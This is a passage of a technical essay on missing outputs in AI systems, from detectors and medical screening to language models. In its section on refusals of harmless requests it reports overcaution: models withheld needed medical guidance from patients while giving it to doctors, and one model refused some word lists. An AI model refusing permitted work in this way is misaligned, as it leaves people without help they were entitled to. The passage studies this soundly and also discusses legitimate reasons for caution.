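| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
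| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system had detected her for more than five seconds. But it discarded her track each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It treated objects classed as "other" as stationary. It could assume that a vehicle or bicycle with no history had a typical goal, such as following the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

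The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to wait one second before responding. Uber called this delay action suppression. It gave the software time to verify the hazard, or the operator time to take over, and Uber had introduced it because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limits. In that case, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to make the collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

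The car could have stopped in the seconds that were lost. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.8 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. According to the NTSB, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, when the system classified Herzberg as a vehicle in the next lane.

The system's miss rate for Herzberg was close to zero if any detected object counts as a hit, and 100% if only the label "pedestrian" counts. Neither figure includes braking, the output that would have saved her. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.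 After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable.

In a more recent case, on 19 April 2026, five driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones, as another had done eight days earlier. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. In its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo said the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. It said the Bay Area cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so some of them may have detected the cones and driven through anyway. The new software recognises construction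 zones better, gives them more weight, and slows the car down when it might be in one.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another Waymo recall that spring. An empty car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The detection had worked, so a lower miss rate would not have helped. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely.

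### When to reject an input

A system can avoid some wrong answers by giving none. The standard rule for when to do so goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a correct answer 0, and a rejection c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering with that class is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Rejecting is cheaper when c < 1 − p, which is the same as

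p < 1 − c

If a rejection is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the system should answer only when the top class has a probability of at least 0.9. If a rejection is at least half as bad as a mistake and there are only two classes, the system should never reject, because the top class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

The rule is the best one for these penalties if the probabilities are right, but an overconfident network's probabilities are too high. If a network is right in only 80% of the cases it scores at 0.95, the rule accepts them all, even though answering them incurs an average penalty of 0.2, twice the penalty for rejecting them. Developers can reduce the problem by calibrating the scores, which means adjusting them to match how often the network is right on labelled examples.

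The simple version also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is seldom true in medicine. Suppose that the penalty is 100 for missing a disease, 5 for a false alarm, and 2 for a rejection, after which a specialist looks at the photograph. Let q be the probability of disease. The average penalty is 100q for answering "healthy" and 5(1 − q) for answering "diseased", so the system should answer "healthy" when q is below 2%, "diseased" when it is above 60%, and reject everything in between. If a patient has a 5% chance of disease, the system would send them home under the simple rule with c = 0.1, because "healthy" is 95% likely to be correct. With the unequal penalties, it would refer the photograph to a specialist.

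A system's coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Accuracy figures often leave out rejected inputs, so they are hard to interpret without the coverage. For example, suppose a system screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. It rejects 200 patients, including 30 of the sick ones, and recognises the disease in 68 of the remaining 70 sick patients. It misses only 2.9% of the sick patients it answers for, but it has identified only 68 of the 100 people who need treatment. What happens to the 30 sick patients it rejected depends on the clinic.

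Coverage can be this low in practice. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* reports tests of two retinal programs on 1,716 patients. IDx-DR could not analyse the images of 438 patients, and another 133 lacked the images it required, so it gave a result for only 66.7%. RetCAD recommended excluding eyes from 120 patients because of poor image quality but scored them anyway. This gives the clinic more information, but staff may be tempted to trust a score despite its warning.

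### Retinal screening in Thailand

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how rejected images affect patients in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used Google's retinal software. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere, which could take ten weeks. The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with accuracy above 90%.

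But it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold, while the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed no disease and the trip was pointless. They also lost time retaking or editing pictures. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the software ran on remote computers. One nurse said a clinic had managed only ten patients in two hours.

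Here c was far higher than the designers had probably assumed, and much of the burden fell on patients. Specialists would have had more work too. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million people. If a fifth of them needed a specialist only because of a bad photograph, specialists would have 540,000 more appointments a year, or 2,700 each.

Whether the rejections were omission failures depends on which inputs the requirement treats as valid. A requirement limited to sharp, well-lit photographs may exclude the rejected images, but the useful requirement covers the photographs Thai clinics actually take, and the software failed on a fifth of those. A laboratory test on high-quality scans could not have revealed this problem.

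The researchers reduced the number of patients who travelled unnecessarily without changing the network. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that they changed the study's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records, instead of automatically referring every such patient. In a larger Thai trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, but this figure combines disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so we can't tell from it how many referrals were due to rejection alone.

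Rejection rates still vary widely. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of retinal screening in practice, reports rates from 3% to 24% in several deployed systems. It also describes one study where the software rejected 36% of images while an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. Cataracts and small pupils were among the reasons for rejection.

A low rejection rate is not necessarily better. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a test of a program on 686 eyes at a health centre in Moga, India. Human graders found 50 of the eyes ungradable, including 21 with cataracts, but the program rejected only four. It also missed 73.5% of the 34 eyes with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling in the central part of the retina. Stricter rejection of poor images would probably not have prevented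 these misses, because the human graders could read those 34 eyes.

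## Finding missing output in language models

A language model can leave out the whole reply, the end of the reply or one sentence in the middle, and the reader often can't tell that anything is missing. A hospital program, for example, might send a doctor's notes to a language model and ask for a discharge letter covering diagnosis, treatment, medicines, allergies and follow-up. Text can go missing from the letter in four ways, and each needs its own check.

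| Form | What the hospital gets | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reply | Nothing, or only spaces | A log of each reply's length and stop reason |
| Reply cut short | A letter that ends halfway through the medicines | The stop reason, and schema validation |
| Incomplete reply | A fluent letter that leaves out the penicillin allergy | Comparison with a list of required items |
| Refusal | A polite note declining to handle medical records | A test set of prompts that people have labelled harmless |

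The stop reason is a code that the model's provider returns with each reply. It shows whether the model produced its end marker, reached a length limit or triggered a filter. In schema validation, ordinary software checks that a reply has every required field and that each field holds the right kind of value. This catches a letter with no allergies field, but it allows a blank field unless the developer rules that out. An empty list can mean either that the patient has no allergies or that the model skipped them. Requiring an explicit value such as "none recorded" removes this ambiguity, though the value can still be wrong.

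Log and schema checks take almost no work and can run on every reply. Labelling prompts and listing required items takes expert work, so testers usually do it only for a sample.

### Why an empty translation can score best

Machine translation researchers found that a model can give its highest score to an empty reply. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer texts tend to have lower probabilities.

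Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.6, which is high for a choice among tens of thousands. The translation's probability is

0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.000037

Suppose the model also gives a probability of 0.0001 to producing the end marker immediately. The empty translation's probability has no other factors, so it is almost three times as probable as the good translation. With these numbers, a good translation of 18 tokens is still slightly more probable than the empty one, but one of 19 tokens is less probable. The good translations together may be far more probable than the empty one, but each is compared with it separately.

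Translation programs rarely return blanks, because they don't search for the most probable complete text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it starts with a word with probability 0.6 rather than the end marker with probability 0.0001. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial translations, such as the ten most probable, and the end marker is usually not among the ten most probable first tokens.

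Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program that finds the most probable translation. Adding a token can't raise a translation's probability, so the program can drop any partial translation that is less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Greedy decoding and beam search with a beam of ten never returned an empty translation. On BLEU, which rates similarity to a human translation from 0 to 100, beam search scored 30.3 and the exact search scored 2.1.

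Beam search with a beam size of ten failed to find the highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and those failures kept its translations usable. A stronger model still gave the empty translation the highest score for 25.8% of sentences. Forbidding very short translations didn't solve the problem either. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source sentence's length, many of the highest-scoring ones were only slightly longer than that minimum.

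### Later explanations

One cause of missing output is label smoothing, a training technique meant to keep models from becoming overconfident. Instead of training the model to give the correct token a probability of 1, developers set the target at about 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. In *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, Liang, Wang and Cao (2022) calculated the effect on a perfectly trained model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An empty translation consists of only the end marker, which always gets a probability of at least 0.1/32,000, or about 0.000003. A translation of T tokens gets at most about 0.9ᵀ, which falls below that minimum at 121 tokens. Beyond that length, the model gives the empty translation a higher probability than any full translation, however good.

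Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, measured the effect of label smoothing in real models. For German to English, the geometric mean probability of the tokens in the human translation was about 0.67 without smoothing and 0.60 with it. Over 20 tokens, these averages multiply to 0.00034 and 0.000037. The empty translation's probability fell less, from 0.00013 to 0.00008, so smoothing made it more probable than a 20-token human translation.

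But smoothing can't be the main cause. In a test on 200 German sentences with a very wide beam, 52.5% of the translations were empty with smoothing and 43% without it. Shi and colleagues found that the end marker was a larger cause. Every training sentence ends with the same marker, so the model gives this common token some probability at every position, even at the start, where it never occurred in training. When they used a different marker for each sentence length, the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) reports another partial remedy, sparse models, which can give a token a probability of exactly zero. In these models, the empty text beat the beam search result much less often.

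*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a model with no error can give a blank output the highest score. Suppose a request has a million equally good answers and one training example in a thousand is blank by mistake. A model that reproduces these frequencies perfectly gives the blank a probability of 0.001 and each good answer about 0.000001. More open-ended requests have more good answers, so each answer gets a smaller share. This fits the paper's results for LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023. Its highest-scored reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further on full replies.

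Chat programs generally pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a blank reply with a probability of 0.0001 appears about once in 10,000 replies, even if other replies score higher. A service that sends a million replies a day would send about 100 blank ones.

### Replies that run out of tokens

In 2026, testers have seen blank replies with a more ordinary cause. Many current models write hidden reasoning before the visible reply, and both can count towards the same output limit. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the visible reply is blank.

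Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, found blank replies while testing six models on 60 medical scenarios, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 returned no text in 86 of 600 replies, and 85 of those 86 had used exactly 2,048 tokens. None of its replies with text reached the limit. GPT-5.2 left 73 of 220 replies blank when the question came from a doctor, and none of 220 when a patient asked about the same kind of case. For one question about rationing insulin, nine of ten replies to the doctor were blank and the tenth was clinically excellent.

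Gringras's software had labelled the 85 replies "content-filtered", but it had not saved the stop reasons, so he could not tell whether a filter or the token limit had stopped them. The limit seems much more likely, because a filter would probably not have stopped 85 replies at exactly the same length. The same limit also cut other replies short. When a psychiatrist asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 how to wean a patient off a sedative, four of its five replies stopped mid-sentence.

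Larger token limits make missing answers rarer but don't eliminate them. According to *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (2026), a developer who uses Claude Opus 5 through the service OpenRouter can allot up to 128,000 tokens to reasoning. That is also the model's limit for reasoning and answer together, so the largest setting may leave no room for an answer. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a better way to record missing answers. Its evaluation set a limit of 24,000 tokens and counted refusals and connection errors separately from replies that it could not read, such as those that ran out of tokens before the answer. These failures need different remedies, since a higher limit can help when a reply runs out of tokens but not when the model refuses.

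### Comparing a reply with what it should contain

An incomplete reply has a normal length and stop reason, and it can satisfy the schema. To find what it lacks, testers need a list of what it should contain. People who have not seen the reply should write the list, as with the pedestrian labels in the previous section. The omission rate is the number of missing items divided by the number required. A letter that covers 19 of 20 required items has an omission rate of 5%, but the missing item may be a patient's penicillin allergy. Testers therefore also need to weight each item by the harm its absence could do.

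In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) defined errors of omission and commission for medical advice. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, across 100 cases based on real questions from family doctors to specialists. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counted as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counted as an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed that it was.

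In tests that ran into mid-2026, individual systems gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, which made severe errors in 37% of cases. The worst system made severe errors in only about a third fewer cases than this adviser, and the best in over 90% fewer.

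The share of omissions is partly due to strict grading software, which often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a family doctor may not treat as part of the question. But a plan needs to state such things if a busy doctor will follow it to the letter. Doctors can also introduce omissions themselves, as in a trial with 101 physicians where many left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them in the chat.

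### As the number of instructions grows

Long lists of instructions make omissions more likely. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, measured this with IFScale, a test that asks for a business report containing between 10 and 500 particular words. A program can check the result exactly. Leaving out "accountability" altogether counts as an omission, while writing "accountable" instead counts as a modification. When the list had 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them and missed about 160. As the lists grew, omissions came to outnumber modifications, in one model by 35 to 1.

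Those results are out of date. Arize, which sells monitoring software, describes a May 2026 rerun in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

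With long enough lists, this test produced all four forms of missing text. DeepSeek's reports left out words. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole budget on reasoning and returned little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and apologized that the task was impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some lists, apparently because words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" triggered a safety filter. A score based only on word counts would treat all four as poor instruction-following, although they need very different remedies.

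Including a given word is about the easiest instruction there is, so the rerun says little about harder ones. *Instruction Capacity* covers a wider range in its survey of earlier tests. There Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes a 2026 experiment with 10 to 160 rules, in which almost no reply from any of five models met every rule once there were 80. This is compatible with high scores on individual rules. If a model follows each rule with a probability of 0.99, independently, it follows all 80 in only

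0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45

or 45% of replies. In another 2026 experiment in the survey, instructions for the end of the reply suffered most when the model also had a demanding task to do, and repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored them.

The strongest models now seem to follow instructions almost as well when a developer adds more instructions elsewhere in a document. *LIFT* (2026) kept the number of instructions per section fixed and increased the total in steps. GPT-5.5's score fell by 1.5% per step and Kimi K3's hardly fell, while the score of GPT-5 nano, a small model, fell by 5.5% per step.

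### Can a language model find the gap?

Experts are expensive, so developers often have one language model judge another's replies. This works poorly for finding omissions. In one experiment that Kutomanov cites, models received ten instructions at once. A judge model scored their replies at 0.657, whereas a program that checked the same instructions scored them at 0.213.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested whether language models can tell what has been removed from a text. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and records of code changes, gave models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its reported lines that were missing. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2%,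 and no model exceeded 40% on code. The task was far easier when lines were added instead of deleted, with all three models tested on poems scoring about 99.5%.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to others in the input. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no tokens to attend to. When they put a visible placeholder at each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't provide a fix, because placing the markers requires already knowing where the gaps are.

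Newer models do much better on some of these tasks. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) describes a rerun on 3,278 examples with Claude 4 Sonnet. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores that appear to come from this rerun, although it labels the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores are 98.6% for poems and 100% for numbers, but only 44.7% or 23.4% for code, depending on how the researchers had the test software written. An ordinary file-comparison program finds every deleted line in literal text like this, so no model is necessary.

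Omissions are harder to find in a discharge letter because it rewords the notes, so comparing lines doesn't help. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines judge models that look for errors in clinical notes. A panel checked the errors that the judges reported and upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses and 24.6% of the inventions, but only 6.1% of the omissions. When a note leaves out a symptom, the judge has no passage to quote as evidence. Listing the facts that should be there and asking about each in turn helped, because a question such as "Does the letter mention the penicillin allergy?" has the judge check for the presence of a specific fact. A program that searched freely for a better judge prompt arrived at the same method.

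### Refusals of harmless requests

To measure unnecessary refusals, testers collect requests that people have labelled harmless, including some that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and count how many the model declines. They also need harmful requests, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. Searching replies for "I can't help" misses some refusals, because a reply can give long general advice and still withhold what the user asked for.

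The rate of missing output depends heavily on the requests. In Gringras's medical scenarios, between 7% and 12% of each model's audited replies left something out because of a safety refusal, excluding GPT-5.2's blank replies. These rates may not apply to ordinary use, because Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered caution in at least four models, apart from a few controls in which caution was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the reasons for the omissions, without an independent check. Gringras also objects that tests of over-refusal usually count refusing to tell a joke the same as refusing to help in an emergency.

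A refusal may not be a failure, since there are good reasons for caution. A model cannot examine a patient, and the patient often cannot tell a safe dose from a lethal one. One of Gringras's controls is a request for an insulin dose without the figures needed to calculate it, and another is a request to identify a pill that might be counterfeit fentanyl. Any confident answer to either could kill someone. A refusal also makes it clear to the user that something is missing, unlike the fluent letter that omits the allergy.

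The reason to count refusals as omissions is what happens to the user afterwards. In one scenario, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years and has ten days of pills left. The psychiatrist has retired, the family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and the next appointment is six weeks away. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in all five replies to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, it gave a schedule every time.

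The model's ability to produce a schedule doesn't show that it should have given the patient one. A psychiatrist can adjust a schedule and watch for seizures, and no guideline endorses the ten-day schedule in Gringras's own model answer. The results across five models are better evidence. Replies to doctors covered 82.0% of the necessary actions that tend to trigger safety training, while replies to patients covered 68.9%. For other necessary actions, coverage was 72.9% for doctors and 71.2% for patients. If the models had simply understood the doctors' questions better, coverage of both kinds of action should have been clearly lower for patients.

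Gringras suggests that training penalises harmful statements heavily and omissions hardly at all. If so, the penalty for rejection in Chow's rule (see the previous section) is close to zero, and a model should refuse unless it is almost certain. This is plausible, but he had also predicted that models with more safety training would withhold more from patients, and the five models showed no such pattern.

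A refusal, like any other abstention, should reasonably count as a failure only where an answer was required. For the alprazolam patient, the requirement might include a warning about seizures and a realistic way to get more pills, but leave the schedule to a doctor. Opus would then pass, but if the schedule were also required, it would fail on that item alone.

Scoring item by item also avoids a flaw in Gringras's first scoring guide, which capped the harm score at 1 out of 4 if a reply offered at least one practical way forward. A refusal that pointed to the emergency department therefore received a low harm score. A judge model using this guide found no harm from omission in 86.6% of the replies where a more detailed evaluation found some. Two physicians using the same guide largely agreed with the judge model, so a better judge would not have solved the problem.

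## Limiting how often an output is missing, with statistics and proofs

A plain layered network computes some output for every input, so a guarantee that it always produces one is trivial. One small detector in a 2026 competition outputs 845 boxes for every picture, even one of a blank wall. The useful requirement is that when a person is in the picture, the whole system produces a box around that person that passes the confidence cut-off in time.

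A cut-off of zero would let all 845 boxes through, so the system would miss hardly anybody, but false detections would keep the car from ever moving. At a usable cut-off, engineers can use statistics to limit the miss rate, and they can prove that small changes to one particular picture won't make a detection disappear.

### Testing without a single miss

Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in every one of n independent trials. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

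(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a miss support a miss rate below 1%, and a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials. If the test plan allows for one miss, the second number rises to about 4.7 million. The 95% confidence means that a detector with a miss rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. If twenty companies each test a detector that is just over the limit, about one will pass.

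The bound has strict conditions, which *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) lists for a similar argument: the trials must be independent, the system must not change, and the mix of situations must stay the same. Engineers who retrain a detector after a miss therefore have to start counting trials again, and three million daylight trials without a miss don't support any particular miss rate at night.

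Independence is the easiest condition to break by accident. A car that takes ten pictures a second collects 3 million in 83 hours, but if each pedestrian stays in view for 100 pictures, those pictures show only 30,000 people. If the detector finds each person in all of their pictures or in none, the test supports a miss rate of one in 10,000 rather than one in a million.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, had this problem when they wanted to limit the share of wrong boxes among those accepted by a detector that uses lidar (laser distance measurements). When they counted whole recordings as the independent units, neither KITTI nor nuScenes, two widely used driving datasets, had enough recordings to show that the detector met any of their limits.

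Wrong labels can also hide misses. Suppose a detector misses 30 people in 3 million trials, and the labellers overlook the same 30. The records show no misses and support a rate below one in a million, but the true rate in the test was ten in a million. For a target this low, the labellers have to be more reliable than the detector, at least on the people it misses.

### Choosing the cut-off with conformal risk control

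The zero-failure bound applies to a detector whose cut-off is already fixed. Conformal risk control is a way to choose the cut-off. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proved that the method keeps the expected error below a target for any model, as long as the error never rises when the model's output becomes more inclusive. Misses usually meet this condition, because a lower cut-off keeps every box that a higher one would.

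The engineer needs n labelled calibration pictures that played no part in training. For each cut-off t, let R(t) be the share of pedestrians missed in a picture, averaged over these pictures. If α is the target, the engineer chooses the highest cut-off for which

n/(n + 1) · R(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration pictures and a target of 5%, this becomes

0.999 · R(t) + 0.001 ≤ 0.05

so R(t) can be at most 0.049/0.999, or about 4.9%. If each picture shows one pedestrian, the detector may miss 49 of the 999.

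The term 1/(n + 1) counts the next picture the car will take as a complete miss, which brings the total to 50 misses in 1,000 pictures, or exactly 5%. If the next picture is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its expected miss rate is at most 5%.

This method needs many calibration pictures to guarantee a very low miss rate. With n pictures, the target can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 pictures. With exactly that many, the detector must not miss anyone in them.

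At the lowest cut-off, the detector also has to find enough pedestrians. If the network never proposes a box for someone, or non-maximum suppression deletes it, no cut-off can give that person a box. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that enough boxes remain after suppression. The definition of a miss also matters, because the paper's two main measures for setting the cut-off compare the number of boxes with the number of real objects, without checking where the boxes are. By these measures, three boxes around lampposts would make up for three missed pedestrians. With a 2% target, one detector kept an average of 19 or 26 boxes per picture, depending on the measure.

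### When the weather changes

The guarantee requires the calibration pictures and the next picture to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Pictures drawn at random from one pool meet this condition, but it fails if the calibration pictures were taken on sunny days and the car then drives at night. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists changes in weather, lighting and sensors among the things that can break exchangeability in driving.

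*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tested a standard detector, YOLOv8x, with a target of missing at most 20% of objects. The detector missed 25.1% in fog when a single cut-off was used for all weather, and between 28% and 36% at night when the cut-off was calibrated on clear days.

Calibrating a separate cut-off for each condition brought the miss rate back within the target. These cut-offs produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per picture in fog, rain, snow and sand, and between 43 and 117 at night. At ten pictures a second, 117 per picture is 1,170 a second, so no car could use the output even though the guarantee holds. Choosing the right cut-off also requires knowing the current conditions, and the methods Taylor and colleagues tried for recognising the weather from the camera alone could not isolate fog.

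They therefore propose setting the price of a miss instead of the miss rate. Let λ be the number of false alarms that the engineer would accept to avoid one miss, and let p be the probability that a box contains a real object. Dropping the box has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Keeping it is cheaper when

p > 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the system keeps every box that is more than 10% likely to be real. This rule is close to Chow's rule for rejecting inputs and, like Chow's, depends on accurate probabilities. It keeps the number of false alarms tolerable but no longer guarantees a miss rate. Taylor and colleagues plan to restore that guarantee by applying conformal risk control to λ.

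A guarantee about false alarms can even cause misses. Some of Patel and Jung's cut-offs still met their limit on wrong boxes when conditions changed, but they did so by rejecting most of the correct boxes too. A picture with no accepted boxes counts as having no errors, so a detector that rejects nearly everything meets the limit. Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct boxes each cut-off keeps.

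### An average is not a promise about one person

A detector can meet a 5% target while missing everyone in a group that makes up 5% of pedestrians, provided it finds everybody else. Engineers can calibrate separately for groups they can name, such as children, if they have enough pictures of each. But as Andéol and colleagues note, no method can give a guarantee for each individual picture without further assumptions.

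The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on pictures of polyps in the gut, with 1,000 calibration pictures and a target of missing 10% of each polyp's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The measured rate was probably above 10% in nearly half of the splits, though part of this variation comes from the limited number of test pictures. An engineer who calibrates only once may prefer Learn then Test, the stricter method that Patel and Jung used. It keeps the expected error below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for the calibration set actually drawn.

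Ordinary conformal classification can itself produce a missing output. It keeps every label whose score meets a limit set from calibration data, so that the resulting set contains the right label with, say, 95% probability. Suppose the limit is a probability of at least 0.4, and the network gives a blurred picture 0.35 for "pedestrian", 0.33 for "cyclist" and 0.32 for "post". No label qualifies, so the set is empty. The guarantee still holds, because the empty set counts as one of the permitted 5% of errors. A developer can always include the most probable label, which preserves the guarantee because it only makes the sets larger, or could treat an empty set as an abstention.

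### Proving that a detection survives

Verifiers, programs that try to prove a property for every input in a region, can rule out some omissions completely. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark based on YOLOv2, an older one-stage detector. The benchmark's developers replaced most of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network that takes 52-by-52-pixel pictures as input. The resulting network divides each picture into 13 by 13 cells and outputs five boxes per cell, for the total of 845 boxes mentioned above.

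Each task starts from one picture and a limit on how much its pixels may change. The verifier has to prove that, for every allowed change, at least one box still identifies the same object with a confidence above the cut-off. The best verifier proved this for 66 of 72 tasks and left six undecided. No verifier found a counterexample, which is less surprising because the developers had trained the network to withstand such changes. For a different YOLO detector in the competition, verifiers proved 11 properties and found counterexamples to 28.

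A proof of this kind is much stronger than a test because it covers every permitted change, including changes nobody would think to try. But the pictures are tiny, and shrinking a picture from 1,920 pixels wide to 52 would leave a 40-pixel-tall pedestrian about one pixel tall. The proof also covers only the network's raw output, so non-maximum suppression could still delete the box afterwards.

Network size is no longer the main obstacle. In the same competition, the best verifier proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. A more basic limit is that each proof covers only one picture and its close variants. Suppose a proof covers brightness changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each pixel. If a person in a black coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a white wall, the pixels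 at the edge of the coat change by almost 255 levels. A viewer would barely notice the difference, but the proof doesn't cover the new picture.

### Why nobody can state the full requirement

A verifier needs a formula for the inputs as well as one for the output. It is easy to write a formula for "every pixel is within 2 levels of its value in this picture", but hard to write one for "the picture contains a pedestrian", because people appear in any pose, clothing and light, and are often half hidden behind something else. A formula that picked out exactly the pictures that contain a pedestrian would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network.

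Engineers could use a second network as the definition, but the proof would then show only that the two networks agree. If both fail to detect people in wheelchairs, the proof will succeed even though the car misses them.

A better substitute is a program that draws the pictures. In one of the competition's benchmarks, an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A network draws the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The benchmark reuses an earlier model that joins this network to the steering network, so a verifier only has to handle ranges of four numbers. Several verifiers settled all 60 properties, which concern the steering output. Engineers could try the same approach for a pedestrian at distances from 5 m to 50 m. The proof would cover every pedestrian the program can draw,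 but only tests on real pictures could show whether the drawn pedestrians resemble the people the car will meet.

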